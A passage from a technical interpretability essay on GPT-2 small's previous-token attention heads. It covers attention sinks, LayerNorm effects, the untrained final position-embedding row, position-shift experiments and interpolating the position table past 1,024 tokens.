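If attention were spread evenly, the first position would get about 0.034, so replacing its vector removes the sink completely. The token at that position makes almost no difference. The query bias accounts for a little over half of the effect. Without it, the first position still gets about seven times its even share, so other terms in the score must also contribute.

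A sink reduces attention to all other tokens by the same proportion. If it takes 30%, a head that would otherwise give the previous token 58% gives it 41%, and the ranking of the other tokens stays the same. Kamoda and colleagues cite a finding that in GPT-2 medium, the first position's value vector is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. If GPT-2 small is similar, a strong sink would weaken the head's record of the previous token without adding much from the first position.

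A recency slope weakens the sink as the text grows, because the first position gets further away. If the idealised head has a slope of 1 per token, a self-penalty of 3 and a fixed bonus of 10 for the first position, the previous token gets practically no attention at position 2, about 23% at position 10, and is back to 58% by position 15. (Scores in this section include the division by 8.) Real slopes are less regular, but the example shows that a head could fail at position 2 and work well soon afterwards.

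It also shows why results from 40 tokens may not carry over to position 500. The paper reports similar results for other text lengths, without giving figures. Its average over 96 heads is also a poor guide to any single head. For example, on random tokens L4H11 can give the first position only about 1% of its attention, since nearly all the rest goes to the previous token.

### The first hundred rows

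The first layer has its own sink, which depends on LayerNorm. Kamoda and colleagues found that row 0 has exceptionally high variance, so LayerNorm divides everything at the first position by a larger number. The position score at this position is negative before normalization, so the larger divisor brings it closer to zero and raises it relative to its neighbours. For example, a score of −10 becomes −5 when divided by 2, but −2.5 when divided by 4.

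Kamoda and colleagues compare this to an "if-then" rule that applies only to the first position. By position 500, the recency slope in L0H7 and L0H1 has become larger than the effect, and softmax gives the first position very little attention.

Position 2 is also in an unusual part of the table. According to *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, the first 100 or so rows are more widely spaced than later ones and seem to vary in partly different directions. Leaving those rows out of the analysis removes the helix's frayed end, and three directions then explain noticeably more of the variance. Leaving them out hardly changes the results for the GPT-2 models that the Stanford group retrained, so the irregularity is a product of OpenAI's training run rather than a requirement of the architecture.

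The wider spacing could help or hurt a head that looks one token back. If the head reads the directions in which these rows vary, each step changes its score more, so the slope is steeper. If it reads only the directions of the later helix, its scores for neighbouring positions may differ less than they do at position 500. Computing the first layer's positional kernels at query positions 10, 50, 100 and 500 would show which happens there. Gibson also found that the vectors' lengths settle only after about 100 positions, so the LayerNorm divisor, which also depends on the token, varies more with position here than it does later.

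### LayerNorm towards the end of the window

In the slowly decaying heads of the first layer, a 15% difference in LayerNorm's divisor hardly matters around position 500 but moves a key's score by about 0.75 around position 1,000. One step along the text changes the score in such a head by only about 0.04, so a shift of 0.75 equals about 19 steps, enough for a token well back in the text to score higher than a closer one. Rare words, which have longer embeddings, should therefore get slightly less attention near the end of the window than they would in the middle. The effect should reverse where the position score is negative, as it is at the start.

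This probably makes previous-token attention a little noisier late in the window without breaking it. Suppose the 15% is about two standard deviations. At position 1,000, the divisor then adds random variation with a standard deviation of about 0.4 to each key's score. If the content scores already have a standard deviation of 1, the combined standard deviation is about 1.07, which hardly changes how often a wrong token outscores the previous token.

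These figures come from first-layer heads that reach back about 50 tokens. No one has published equivalent figures for L0H7, L2H2 or L4H11. Repeating the web-text check at position 1,000 would show whether the effect is as large for L0H7. Extending the analysis to L2H2 and L4H11 would first require knowing the length of the residual stream at their layers and how much it varies between tokens. *Positional Kernels of Attention Heads* has kernels for every head, but only at position 512, where this distortion is close to its smallest.

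### The untrained last row

Row 1,023 has far lower variance than its neighbours, and Kamoda and colleagues suspect that training never changed it much. Training compares the output at each position with the next token, and a 1,024-token sequence has no next token after position 1,023. The row can't affect the error at any other position either, because the causal mask stops earlier positions from attending to it. It therefore gets no learning signal and is probably still close to the small random values it started with.

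The effect is visible in the first layer. Kamoda and colleagues plotted L0H0's position–position term, without LayerNorm, for the last five query positions. The curves for 1,019 to 1,022 are nearly identical, while the curve for 1,023 is flat and close to zero. At 1,023, this term therefore does not help the head distinguish near tokens from far ones.

A head at position 1,023 can still use the bias term, whose value for each key doesn't depend on the query, so position 1,022 should still score higher than 1,021. The current token's key also uses the untrained row, so its position score should be close to zero, well below its neighbours' scores. If so, first-layer heads would attend less to the current token at 1,023 than at any other position, and a local head such as L0H7 could behave like a previous-token head there.

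L2H2 is at greater risk because its slope depends on comparing the query's position with the key's, and the query at 1,023 has almost no position signal from the table. L4H11 might be less affected if it works by matching tokens, provided that the earlier heads still copy mostly from the right place. Comparing each head's attention at 1,022 and 1,023 on the same texts would test this in a few minutes. The result matters only for predictions made from a completely full window, since no other position attends to 1,023.

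### Moving a text along the table

A more direct test of relative attention is to keep the text the same and change only its position numbers. If a head uses relative position to find the previous token, it should attend to that token whether the text starts at position 1 or position 600.

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) proves that, in a model with absolute positions, a shift in position almost always changes the attention between two tokens. The exceptions are special cases, such as a position table that repeats exactly with the length of the shift. The proof doesn't establish how large the change is, so it is compatible with the first-layer kernels being nearly invariant. Ordinary training doesn't enforce that invariance, as *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out, so measurement is needed to tell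 whether it holds.

Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known tests of this kind in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*. They kept the first token at its normal position and shifted the rest of the sentence by $k$ places. With $k = 100$, for example, the second token got the position normally given to the 102nd. Keeping the first token fixed improved results for all their models, which makes sense for GPT-2 given how much its sink depends on row 0.

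One test of position shifts used BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. A model passes a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. GPT-2 did much worse when the sentences' positions were shifted, and over 70% of sentences had their lowest perplexity with no shift. OPT 350M handled shifts better than a GPT-2 model of similar size. Both have periodic position tables, so periodicity alone doesn't make a model robust to shifts.

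*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports milder effects. GPT-2's most likely next word stayed the same under moderate shifts, though less reliably than in models with rotary embeddings. The tests covered only three sentences, one of which was "The capital of France is". Sinha and colleagues use the same sentence in a code example for GPT-2 medium, where a shift of ten changes the prediction from "Paris" to "the". Their shifted version also has two extra special tokens in front, so the shift may not be the only cause. Both sets of results can be right, because a shift can make a whole sentence less probable without changing the most likely next word.

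Neither work measured attention to the previous token. Sinha and colleagues examined attention in 5,000 BLiMP sentences, with shifts of 100, 200 and 300, and found "drastic differences" in every layer of GPT-2. But they measured the average distance over which each head attends, adjusted for sentence length, and a change in the sink alone could alter that average a great deal. If a perfect previous-token head moved 20% of its attention to the first position, its average distance at position 5 would rise from 1 to 1.8.

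The test makes such a change likely because the first token stays at row 0 while the rest of the sentence moves to later rows of the table. For an idealised head whose score falls by 0.04 per step, a gap of 100 rows lowers the first token's score by 4, which cuts its attention relative to nearby tokens by a factor of about 55. The distances between the remaining tokens don't change, so the order in which the head ranks them could stay the same.

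The shift also creates a conflict that never occurs in training. A token at row 105 normally has 105 tokens before it, but in the shifted sentence it has only five. The causal mask gives the model a second position signal, which no longer matches the table. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this kind of mismatch explains why left-to-right models did worse. RoBERTa, which attends in both directions and has no causal mask, was the only model whose BLiMP score didn't drop sharply.

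For L4H11, the best approach is to run two versions of the test:

1. Keep the first token at row 0 and give a 50-token random passage the rows from $k$ onwards, with nothing in between.
2. Put the same passage at the same rows, but fill the gap with random tokens, so that the mask and the table agree.

If L4H11 finds the previous token only in the second version, it depends on agreement between the two signals. If it fails in both versions at the same values of $k$, the problem is in that part of the table. Rows 100 to 1,022 should give nearly the same result in the second version if the account of the recency slope is right.

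Padding can accidentally shift a text's positions. Software often processes texts of different lengths together and adds filler tokens to the short ones. If it adds them at the front and counts them when numbering positions, the real text starts at a later row of the position table. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) found that this affects classifiers with learned absolute positions. Models with rotary embeddings were unaffected in its measurements, and numbering only the real tokens avoids the problem. Anyone plotting attention against position should check for this first, because a padded batch would mix results from different rows of the table.

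### Past 1,024 tokens

GPT-2 small can't process a 1,025th token without modification. Its position embedding table has rows 0 to 1,023, each learned separately, and no formula produces row 1,024. ALiBi and rotary embeddings encode position with a rule, so they always give some value, although it may not be useful.

One solution is to stretch the table. Karypis, McAuley and Karypis (2023), in *Extending Input Contexts of Language Models through Training on Segmented Sequences*, insert new rows between the old ones by linear interpolation. To make the window $\beta$ times as long, they set

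$$p'_i = \left(1 - \frac{i \bmod \beta}{\beta}\right) p_{\lfloor i/\beta \rfloor} + \frac{i \bmod \beta}{\beta}\; p_{\lfloor i/\beta \rfloor + 1} .$$

With $\beta = 2$, for instance, position 801 gets the average of the old rows 400 and 401. Neighbouring tokens are now half an old step apart, so the recency slope is half as steep. We can see what this would do to the idealised heads used earlier, keeping the self-penalty at 3 and the match strength of the L4H11-like aggregator at 16. The last column gives the perplexity that Karypis and colleagues measured for GPT-2 small on scientific papers, with no training on the new rows:

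| Window | Slope per token | Previous token's share, head like L2H2 | Previous token's share, head like L4H11 | Measured perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 58% | 98.8% | 9.31 |
| 2,048 | 0.5 | 38% | 74% | 9.32 |
| 4,096 | 0.25 | 22% | 20% | 13.28 |

The first-layer local heads would spread out in the same way, from an effective token count of 5 to about 10 and then 20.

The perplexity matches the calculation at 4,096 tokens, where the model gets much worse. At 2,048 it is better than the shares would suggest. The extra context may offset some of the damage, since a model trained on full 2,048-token texts reached 8.29. The order signal from the mask alone also doesn't depend on the table, so real heads may lose less than the idealised ones. This is only indirect evidence about previous-token heads, because Karypis and colleagues didn't measure attention in GPT-2, and their model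 had already had a round of training on scientific papers at the normal length.

Training repairs most of the damage. After the model was trained on 1,024-token inputs, each made of four 256-token segments from a longer text with their original position numbers, perplexity fell to 8.47 at 2,048 tokens and 7.99 at 4,096. Each segment is a continuous run, so the heads can relearn what "one back" looks like with the smaller steps. We don't know whether L4H11 attends sharply again or other heads take over.

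Interpolation also spreads the two odd rows at the ends of the table. With $\beta = 4$, positions 1, 2 and 3 contain 75%, 50% and 25% of row 0, and the first MLP might turn some of them into additional sinks. At the other end, the method copies the last row into the remaining positions, so positions 4,092 to 4,095 all have the same position embedding, the untrained row 1,023. The three positions before them contain part of that row. Replacing row 1,023 with a continuation of the curve before stretching the table would keep the untrained values out of all these positions.

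Continuing the helix past its end, instead of stretching it, would preserve the distance between neighbours and therefore the slope. But the straight part of the position score would keep growing beyond its range in training, and LayerNorm's distortion would grow with it. There seems to be no published test of this on GPT-2 small. For text generation, a simpler option is to drop the oldest tokens and renumber the rest from 0. Previous-token heads need only the last few tokens, so this affects them only at the new first token, which no longer has a predecessor.
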